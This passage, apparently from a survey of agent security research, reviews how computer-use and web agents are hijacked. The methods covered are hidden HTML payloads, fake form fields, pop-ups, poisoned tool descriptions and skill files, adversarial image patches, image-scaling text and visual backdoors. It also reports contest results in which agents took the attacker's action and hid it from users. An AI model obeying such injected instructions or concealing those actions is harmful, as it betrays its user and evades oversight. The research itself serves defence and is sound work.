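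Other agents receive a plain screenshot and answer with the coordinates of a click. Claude Computer Use, which Rehberger attacked with a single line of text, works this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, this approach is appealing because many desktop programs have no HTML, and accessibility trees are often incomplete and slow to produce when several programs are open. In 2024 these agents still performed worse than agents that also received text.

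Many agents use both page text and screenshots. SeeAct, a research agent used in several of the experiments below, chooses each action in two stages. In the first, the model receives only the screenshot and describes the next action in words. In the second, it also receives the HTML and picks the element to act on.

### One payload in five places

Suppose the attacker wants the hotel agent to forward a booking confirmation and can put the instruction anywhere on the hotel's page. The table shows which agents would receive the instruction, assuming the software filters nothing and the agent has scrolled to the part of the page that contains it.

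| Where the payload is | Extracted text | HTML | Accessibility tree | Labelled screenshot with accessibility tree | Plain screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTML comment | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Invisible attribute, such as a form field's screen-reader label | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alt text of a photo | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the photo fails to load |
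| Visible banner, written as page text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pop-up drawn as an image, without alt text | No | Only the image's address | Only the image's presence | Yes | Yes |

A developer can remove the first three payloads from the HTML by stripping comments and attributes, but the banner remains because it is part of the content the agent needs to read.

Hiding the payload helps the attacker because a user watching the browser sees nothing unusual. *Genesis* (2025), for example, describes attacks that put the payload in attributes the browser doesn't display or in text with its opacity set to zero. Neither appears in a screenshot. The banner reaches every agent in the table, but people can read it too, which matters less if the user has left the agent to work alone.

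The attacker's access to the page also limits where they can place an injection. A guest can normally add only a visible review, while an advertiser can often supply an image. Adding a comment or attribute to the page's code usually requires control of the website or a flaw in it.

### Attacks through page code

The attack in *EIA* used a copy of a real form field. Suppose an agent is about to type a guest's name into a booking form. The attacker adds a second name field beside the real one, makes it transparent and falsely labels it for screen readers as the place to enter the name. If the agent types the name into the false field, a script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, sends the name to the attacker and deletes the field. The agent then continues with the booking.

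Liao and colleagues tested this attack on SeeAct, using 177 actions that involved personal data on copies of real websites. The most effective version stole the targeted item, such as a name or email address, in 70% of cases.

The researchers also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might include travel dates and a destination. This never worked when the field was invisible. SeeAct decides what to type in its first stage, before it sees any HTML, so the hidden text could change where the agent typed but not what it typed. When the researchers made the field faintly visible, the success rate rose to 16% with GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images and text. This is good evidence that it mattered how the instruction reached the agent, because the agent stayed the same and the main change was that the instruction now appeared in the screenshot.

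In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write payloads for invisible attributes. The model first learned to imitate successful injections, then learned from comparisons between successful and failed ones. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy Microsoft shares and it buys Nvidia shares instead. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of 440 tasks against SeeAct with GPT-4V. An attacker could also change the company name in a finished payload without training or searching again.

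Xu and colleagues required the attack to leave the page's appearance unchanged. If *h* is the original code, *h′* the altered code and *R* the process that turns code into a screenshot, this means

*R*(*h′*) = *R*(*h*).

If a payload is invisible to people viewing a page, it doesn't appear in a screenshot of that page either. An agent that receives only the screenshot therefore gets the same input with or without the attack, so the attack can't affect it.

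Both attacks assume a dishonest website developer or a compromised software library. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that many tests of web agents give the attacker too much power. Someone who controls a checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor, so they have little need to hijack an agent.

### Pop-ups on the screen

Zhang and colleagues attacked agents with pop-ups drawn on the screen. Each pop-up had a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at a certain place and an "OK" button. For agents that used the accessibility tree, they also put the summary and instruction in the alt text. They tested five models from 2024 on 122 fairly easy tasks, 50 on the desktop and 72 on the web.

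On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. The clicks had no further effect in the test, so this rate doesn't show how often an attacker could have installed malware or stolen data.

The researchers then varied the pop-up. The table gives click rates for GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop tasks.

| Version of the pop-up | Plain screenshot | Labelled screenshot with accessibility tree |
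| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Empty alt text | Not applicable | 68.1% |
| "Click here" in place of exact coordinates | 11.3% | 72.8% |
| Virus warning in place of the user's request | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| A guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% |

The last row shows that the agents responded to the words, not just to a new object on the screen. The "click here" version failed against the plain-screenshot agent because the model had trouble working out where "here" was, while the other agent only had to read the number on the pop-up's label.

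The virus warning affected the two agents differently. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text made the model more cautious when the warning also appeared in the accessibility tree, while the plain-screenshot agent tried to resolve the alert by clicking on it. When the alt text was empty, the labelled agent was fooled less often than the plain-screenshot agent had been by the original pop-up. A second input channel, such as the accessibility tree, can therefore weaken an attack that appears only in the screenshot, but an attacker who can write the alt text can remove much of this protection.

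The high click rates also depend on the attacker knowing what the user asked for. On the web tasks, GPT-4o clicked in 62.1% of steps when the pop-up contained the user's real request, but in only 8.0% when the attacker had to guess it.

### From clicks to stolen files

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that go beyond a first click to actions such as uploading a private file or sending a message. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. The payload appears as an advertisement on the first three sites and as a message on the other two. Three language models judge by majority vote whether the agent attempted and completed the attacker's task.

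The highest attack success rate on any platform was 51% for a computer-use agent and 100% for a browser-use agent, which works only inside a web browser. The experiment can't show that screenshots are safer than page code, because the payload was in both the HTML and the screenshot, the two kinds of agent had different test cases, and Anthropic had added defences to its computer-use software that the browser software lacked. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was tested as both kinds of agent, and neither was consistently safer.

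| Platform | Sonnet 3.7 as a computer-use agent | Sonnet 3.7 as a browser-use agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

The user's own task also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how plausible sending one more email looks when the agent is already writing emails.

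### Partial and completed attacks

An agent may start to follow an injection and then fail to finish. Evtimov and colleagues measured starting and finishing separately on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Their attackers can only write what ordinary users can, such as a post, a comment or a bug report. The injection is therefore visible text, so the same test works for agents that read page text and agents that look at screenshots. The attacker has 21 possible goals, including deleting the user's project and gaining ownership of it. Injections often diverted the agents of the time from their tasks, but the agents rarely achieved the attacker's goal because they weren't capable enough.

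This visible text still diverts newer agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ran the benchmark with agents that use tools instead of a mouse. Without added protection, these agents left the user's task to follow the injection in 36% to 61% of cases on Reddit and 15% to 29% on GitLab, depending on the model. These rates include attacks the agents started but didn't finish.

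WASP probably understates the danger in some ways. *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises WASP's attacks for being fixed in advance and rarely reaching their final goal. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that one of the user tasks is to post a set comment on a report, which an agent can do without reading the report or the injection it contains. The paper's stronger version of the task makes the comment depend on whether the report mentions serious data loss, so the agent has to read it.

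In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that start on a website and end on the user's computer. The user might ask for help installing software, and a forum comment adds a harmful step, such as deleting a system folder, as if it were necessary. The researchers combined 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals and worded each pair in four ways, which gave 864 cases. They placed each agent directly on the page with the injection and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

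| Agent, using screenshots | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a user who stops harmful actions | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The gap between attempts and completions was widest for theft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal files in about half the cases on the forum and the file-sharing site but never succeeded there. This was because finding a file, copying it and sending it out took too many steps, whereas deleting a folder takes only one command.

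A low completion rate is weak protection because it may rise as the agent improves. The researchers gave several agents 50 cases in which the attack had been especially successful earlier, but required them to find the page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 50% of the cases and never reached the page in another 15. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 completed 83%. The next version, Opus 4.6, always found the page but recognised the injection half the time, which brought the rate back to 50%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose cases that had worked before, but the comparison shows that better navigation helps the attacker unless the agent also gets better at resisting injections.

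The same study compared observation channels more directly and found that using the accessibility tree could reduce attack success but might also make the agent worse at the user's task. This fits the pop-up results and gives little reason to think that switching to screenshots protects an agent against visible text.

### Phone apps and advertising space

Phone apps are a natural place to attack screenshot agents because the apps often have no HTML for the agent to read. Two groups studied attacks on screenshot agents in 2026, one on phones and one in web browsers, and both called their method MIRAGE.

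In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put readable text where an app's users can normally write, such as a product review or a profile. They started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. One model located the areas that users control, others wrote and checked text that suited each area, and an image editor drew it in the app's own style. This produced 1,111 test screens. The payloads were meant to read like normal content, and the method rejected explicit commands.

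Five models took the attacker's chosen action on 23% to 30% of the screens. Success depended more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Prompts to wait or follow a link worked well, but getting an agent to press "back" was much harder. Average success was 43% on Amazon, where reviews fill much of the screen, and 20% on TikTok. How realistic an injection looked had almost no relation to whether it worked (correlation −0.03).

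The test covered only one action per screen. It also had no comparison with clean screens, so some of the apparent successes may have been mistakes the model would have made without an attack.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a square of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trusted web page, roughly the space an advertiser might buy. They filled it with an adversarial image optimised with white-box access. The agent then took the attacker's intended next action in 95% to 98.5% of cases. In the same test, pop-ups succeeded in 15% to 29% of cases and the EIA attack in 9% to 23%.

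The pop-up rates are far below the 86% that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models and defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted any click on the pop-up, while Dai and colleagues required a particular action. The EIA result is also a poor guide to that attack's original strength, because the original attack relied on changing page code.

An attack on a screenshot agent may not need any instruction. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that pastes harmless icons near the button the agent should press. A search program proposes icons and positions, keeps the most distracting arrangement and adds to it. The paper tests this on 19 models. After the first successful attack on a screen, a model clicked one of the planted icons in more than 15% of further trials, compared with less than 1% for randomly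 placed icons. The attacker had to know the correct button and be able to put icons almost anywhere else on the screen, which is more control than a reviewer or advertiser has.

### Why text attacks remain

Coding agents mostly read text, such as source files, error messages, problem reports and command output. HTML comments, which only one kind of agent in the hotel table receives, can be very useful for attacking coding agents. Code-hosting sites usually display a README as a formatted page without its comments, so someone who checks the page in a browser won't see a payload hidden in a comment, but an agent that opens the underlying file will read it.

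Agents also read text about their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside services. A program called an MCP server sends the agent's software a list of tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The software adds this list to the model's input so the model can choose a tool.

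Whoever controls the server can put a payload in a tool's description. Suppose the user connects a currency converter before asking for the hotel comparison, and its description contains an instruction to include the latest booking confirmation with every conversion. The model may read this before it opens any hotel page. The description could also contain an instruction to use the email account, so the attack might work even if the agent never uses the converter. Checking the description once isn't enough, because the server can send a different one later.

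Skill files raise a harder problem. A skill file tells an agent how to do a type of job, such as preparing an expense claim, and the agent loads it when a task needs it. Users can download skills written by strangers. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, as with a README. If an expense skill includes a step that sends receipts to an outside address, the agent has to judge whether that step belongs to the job.

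Attackers are also still finding better ways to write text injections. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo so that the payload looked like part of a normal workflow and the harmful action came several steps later. They did not change the attacker's goal, the position of the injection or the target tool. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a separate safeguard called TSGuard. The sample is small, but the second increase is too large to dismiss.

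An agent that operates a whole computer may use most of these channels in one task. It can see the hotel's page as a screenshot, read a command's output as text and receive tool descriptions from several servers. If it browses the web through screenshots, it no longer reads the payload in the HTML comment, but it still reads the one in the currency converter's description. Each added channel gives attackers another place to put instructions, although a channel that hasn't been tampered with can sometimes expose a false claim in another, as the accessibility tree partly did with the pop-ups.

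## Images altered to steer an agent

Dai, Ma and colleagues filled their advertising space with an adversarial image, whose pixels an optimiser has adjusted until the model produces a chosen output. Such an image can look like an ordinary, slightly grainy photo. It needs no readable text for a text filter to detect, and an attacker can put it anywhere a site accepts pictures, such as a hotel listing.

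### How a model reads an image

The models behind screenshot agents usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the text as one sequence. Many encoders come from CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

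One common encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and outputs a vector for each square, plus one for the whole image. A text token must have one of the fixed embeddings in the model's vocabulary, but an image vector can take almost any value. An attacker who controls the pixels can therefore give the language model inputs that no sentence could produce.

### Following the gradient

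Let *x* be the screenshot, *q* the text that accompanies it and *y* the output the attacker wants, such as a click or a command. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

minimise over δ: −log *p*(*y* | *q*, *x* + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*.

The loss has the same form as GCG's. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and most of the experiments below let each value change by at most 16. An attacker who controls only one picture on the page also has to keep δ at zero outside that picture.

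The usual method is projected gradient descent:

1. Compute how the loss would change if each colour value rose slightly.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Return any value that has passed its limit to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat.

For example, a value that started at 120 may range from 104 to 136. If it has reached 134 and the next step would add 4, the projection puts it at 136.

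Unlike a token in a GCG suffix, a pixel can change by a tiny amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly and update every value at once, without testing candidate swaps. The attacker also has far more values to adjust, since a patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 color values, while a GCG suffix has about 20 tokens.

### A seller's photo and a captioning model

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker was an ordinary seller who could alter one product photo, covering less than 5% of the page. They wrote 200 tasks for copies of an online shop, a classified-advertising site and a forum. The attacker's goal was either to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a product's colour, or to make it take an action, such as adding the product to the basket. Each test began on the page with the altered content.

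Some of the agents used a captioning model, a small model with public weights that describes each picture in words for the main model. The researchers optimised the photo to make the caption contain text they had chosen, and succeeded 92% of the time. The attack therefore reaches the main model as a text injection and doesn't require access to the main model's weights. The attack achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o.

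If the agent has no open captioning model, the attacker can't compute gradients from any part of it. For this case, Wu and colleagues used four public CLIP models as stand-ins. They adjusted the photo so that its vector moved towards the attacker's text and away from a text they wanted to suppress. The table compares the attacks on agents running GPT-4o.

| What the attacker altered | What the agent received | Attack success rate, per task |
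| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the listing | Page text and screenshot | 40% |
| Photo, optimised against the captioning model | Screenshot and that model's captions | 31% |
| Photo, optimised against CLIP | Screenshot and captions written by GPT-4o | 19% |
| Photo, optimised against CLIP | Screenshot without captions | 10% |

The picture's size greatly affected the CLIP attack's success rate. In a separate simulation, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was 128 pixels across in a 2,048-pixel screenshot and other text described the original picture. It succeeded 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot and no such text. Phone screens may therefore be easier targets, since one picture can fill much of the view.

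Adding a second model, an evaluator, to check the agent's work helped only if the attacker couldn't alter its input. An evaluator that saw a clean caption reduced the captioning attack's success from 31% to 25%, but one that saw the altered caption raised it to 36%. The compromised evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

### Patches that produce a whole program

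Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked the agent's main model directly. Their agents ran on Windows and could execute any Python code written by their model, Llama 3.2 Vision, which is open. The "malicious image patch" covered about a seventh of the screenshot, either in the desktop wallpaper or as a picture in a social media post. It was designed to make the model output a complete short program that either filled the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website, so the agent didn't have to work out how to achieve the attacker's goal.

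A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then optimised patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. On new requests and screenshots, these patches succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled at random.

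The patches also had to still work after the agent processed the screenshot. The software draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, shrinks it to fit the model and can store only whole-number colour values. Aichberger and colleagues kept the patch clear of the boxes, rounded its values after each step and used a version of the resizing operation that gradients can pass through. When they replaced the program that draws the boxes with one they had not optimised the patches for, the success rate fell to between 40% and 98% with the model always choosing its most likely token.

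*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also known as WebInject, altered the whole visible page. Its added code reads the pixels the browser has drawn, changes them slightly and redraws them under the real buttons, which are transparent. The goal was to make the agent click at a randomly chosen point.

Each type of monitor adjusts colours in its own way before the agent takes its screenshot. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate it. Their attack then succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases on five open models, while earlier methods that ignored the conversion succeeded in none. The attacker needs the model's weights and control of the page. Evtimov and colleagues criticised the assumption of page control in other tests of web agents.

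### From screenshot to executed command

A model can output the attacker's command without the command running. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the attack through to its effect on the computer. They put a 700-by-500-pixel patch at a fixed place on two kinds of web page, a software project page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog. They optimised the patch separately for each of five open agent systems, with a limit of about 32 colour levels.

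The 15 attacker goals included copying a private key, deleting a folder and stopping a service. Combining them with the two pages and four harmless user tasks gave 120 cases per system.

| Model in the agent | Output contained the command | Software accepted it as an action | Command had its intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
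| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS always produced the attacker's command but never carried it out, because it tended to click in the wrong place or repeat actions. Other attempts failed because the output had the wrong format or the agent typed into the wrong window. As with the readable injections in *RedTeamCUA*, some of this protection comes from the agents' mistakes and could disappear as agents improve. In some successful cases, the agent ran the command and then went back to the user's task.

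The first column seems to come at least partly from tests on stored screenshots, so the drop in the second column may also reflect testing on a live page, where cropping and compression alter the patch. All the user tasks required the agent to open a terminal (the window for typing commands), which probably made the attack easier than it would be in a task such as a hotel search.

The patch's effect depended on its position. In a separate check, it produced the target command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions.

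### Changing pages and compressed images

A seller can't choose where a shop will display a photo or which products will appear beside it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, account for this when optimising the altered photo. Their method, WebMirage, moves the photo to a different position at each step, changes the neighbouring pictures and updates the labels the agent uses to refer to them.

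They also shortened the target output. An agent may write a paragraph of reasoning before it chooses an item, but its software keeps only the item's label and the action. Optimising for only the label and action cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The 91.9% figure is an average over four agent configurations and includes only clicks the browser actually made. The best earlier attack reached 17.4% by the same measure. When the layout or neighbouring products differed from those used in the optimisation, WebMirage's success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. An adaptation of Wu and colleagues' attack, optimised on a single screenshot, fell to between 0% and 5.5%.

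Ordinary image processing weakened WebMirage but did not stop it. Its success rate was 75.2% after JPEG compression and 82.5% after a slight blur. Random noise as strong as the attacker's changes reduced the rate to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had previously done correctly.

These results show that an unknown layout offers much less protection than it seemed to. But the attacker only had to make the agent choose one product over another when both might suit the request, which is easier than making it run a command it has no reason to run. The attacker also had the weights of the models, which were all open and had at most 34 billion parameters.

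### Models with hidden weights

Adversarial images have transferred poorly to models whose weights the attacker can't read. The largest study of this problem, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), optimised images to make more than 40 open models comply with harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for, and almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimising against eight models together didn't help unless they were very similar to the target.

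An image could lose most of its effect even when the same model was only trained further. One image drew harmful and useful answers about 87.5% of the time from the version it was made for, as scored by an automated judge. After two more passes through the training data, the score was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack. GCG's text suffixes, by contrast, had transferred to several commercial chatbots.

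An altered image that steers an agent running on one model often fails on another. A patch that Aichberger and colleagues optimised for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on all three but not on a fourth. WebMirage succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models and 4.5% to 24% on models from other families.

However, images altered to change what a model recognizes in them do transfer to current commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used an existing technique, projected gradient descent, against public CLIP models. The altered images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, among others. In tests of misidentifying people and evading filters for sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

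Newer methods do better against more recent models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) optimised one image to resemble another, both overall and in local detail, while varying its brightness and colour. They succeeded with 75.0% of 1,000 image pairs on six commercial models. In August 2026 they tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and succeeded with 66.7%. A rival method, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), reached 76.5% on Claude 4.7. These images can also still work after an ordinary upload. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models queried through their normal browser interfaces described an altered photo of a pizza as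 elephants.

Zhang and colleagues explain why an image altered to be misidentified is more likely to work on other models than one altered to carry a jailbreak or injection. Many vision encoders represent the contents of a picture in similar ways, so if one encoder misidentifies an image as an elephant, others are likely to do the same. A jailbreak or injection must also control what the language model does with the picture, which seems to depend much more on the particular model.

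Changing what the model sees in an image can still harm an agent's user. If a photo of a cramped room looks to the model like a suite with a sea view, the agent may book the wrong hotel while following its instructions faithfully. But the attacker can only cause actions that a faithful agent would take if the false picture were accurate, so making a room appear to have a sea view is unlikely to make the agent forward a booking confirmation.

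An attacker could try to make the photo look to the model like a page of written instructions. Jia and colleagues' results are weak evidence that this would work, because they counted a success when another model judged that two captions described roughly the same subject, and conveying a legible sentence is much harder. They also submitted their images on their own, whereas a photo on a web page is a small part of a screenshot. Wu and colleagues' 10% success rate against GPT-4o without captions is closer to a real attack on a closed agent, and some of their goals only required the agent to believe something false.

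### Text that appears when an image shrinks

An image-scaling attack depends on resizing, which usually hinders attackers. The attacker prepares a large picture that looks normal at full size but shows written instructions once the agent's software shrinks it for the model.

The simplest resizing method, nearest neighbour, keeps some pixels and throws away the rest. To shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who wants a white block to become part of a black letter needs to blacken only the pixel that the method will keep. At full size, the block's average value falls from 255 (white) to about 239 (very light grey), but in the small image the block becomes one black pixel.

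Other common methods take a weighted average of several pixels, so the attacker makes the largest changes to the pixels with the most weight. If *D* is the resizing operation and *t* the small image with the hidden text, the attacker looks for

the smallest δ for which *D*(*x* + δ) ≈ *t*.

Because the formula doesn't include the language model, the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. They do need to know the resizing method and the final size, which they may be able to find out by uploading test images. Poor transfer between models is also less of a problem, since any model that can read text in images will read the same words. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this technique to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send out data from a user's calendar.

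The attack suits agents that open image files directly. On a web page, the browser may resize the picture before the agent takes its screenshot, and the software may then resize the screenshot, so the attacker has to predict both steps. Developers can also prevent the attack fairly easily by having the software give all 16 pixels equal weight. The attacker then has to blacken the whole block, which makes the text visible at full size. Showing users the image the model will receive would also expose the attack. Neither measure stops an adversarial image optimised to survive resizing.

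### Visual backdoors

An attacker can also plant a visual backdoor, which makes an agent take a harmful action when a small mark appears on the screen. As with a text backdoor, the attacker uses training examples that pair the mark, perhaps a logo in a corner of a screenshot, with the harmful action. *Poison Once, Control Anywhere*, a 2025 paper on phone agents, studies "clean-text" backdoors, in which only the picture contains the trigger, so somebody who read the text of the training examples would find nothing wrong.

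An attacker makes an adversarial image by searching for pixels that exploit the model's existing weights. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the pixels first, and training changes the weights so that the model responds to them. The trigger can be a plain shape that would have no effect on a clean model.

If an agent misbehaves whenever a particular hotel's photo is on the screen, an investigator could start by showing the photo to a comparable model that was not trained on the suspect data. If that model misbehaves too, the photo is probably adversarial rather than a backdoor trigger. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images can stop working on a model after it is trained a little more.

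Redrawing the suspicious part of the photo would be more informative. A hand-drawn copy of a logo loses the exact pixel values that an adversarial image depends on, but it may still set off a backdoor if the model has learned to recognise the logo. Moving the photo is a weaker test because either kind of attack could survive it or fail. Liu and colleagues' patch failed when they moved it, but WebMirage's images usually kept working, and an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to a mark in only one position.

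The investigator could also search the training data for examples that pair the mark with the harmful action. Using gradients to find an image that causes the behaviour would prove little, since such searches routinely succeed on clean models. If the cause is a backdoor, the developer has to repair or replace the model. Deleting an adversarial photo ends that attack, but the model remains vulnerable to other optimised images.

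## How often attacks succeed against current agents

Many models in the experiments above were small, open or several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to the agents people use now. Better evidence comes from a large public competition and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

Attack success rates vary widely, even for one model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes one test in which an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time, and another in which an attacker trained for the purpose succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts. Most of this gap comes from how the tests were set up.

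### A competition with hidden attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan organised with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

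The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with computer-use agents. In each one, the agent was partway through a task, and the attacker could fill in one piece of text that the agent would read. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

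A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In all but seven scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed it. Users can often inspect a log of their agent's actions, but these logs are long and few people read them closely.

Because of this rule, the published success rates are lower than the rates at which agents were hijacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate in the contest, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it hid the action well enough in only 24% of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

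Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents. But Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 1.1% and 16.2% of attempts, respectively.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across models, the correlation between science score and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods affect a model's safety more than its capability does.

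Other contest rules also affect the rates. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Every try counted in the total, so the rates include a lot of experimenting. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call to aim for, unlike someone who plants an injection in a hotel review. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. That claim seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

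### Attacks that work on many models

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

Whether an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training. Another possible explanation is that the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the most skilled participants, who would have written better attacks for any model.

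In either case, an attacker who can't practise on the target has the best chance of success by practising on the most resistant model available. Attacks developed this way are much more likely to work on the target than adversarial images, since images that make one model follow an instruction rarely work on another.

One especially versatile template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's control panel. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions of it, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models mistake text that imitates their reasoning for their own. However, most of the models in the contest had reasoning turned off, so the strategy may work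 differently when it is on.

### The benchmark built from the contests

Gray Swan has since held more contests and built a benchmark from the attacks that transferred best. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
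| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the rest, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their added protections against injection, while the rival models may have had some, so such protections don't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the contest that produced the attacks, because participants tailored the attacks to those models, which therefore tend to do worse on them.

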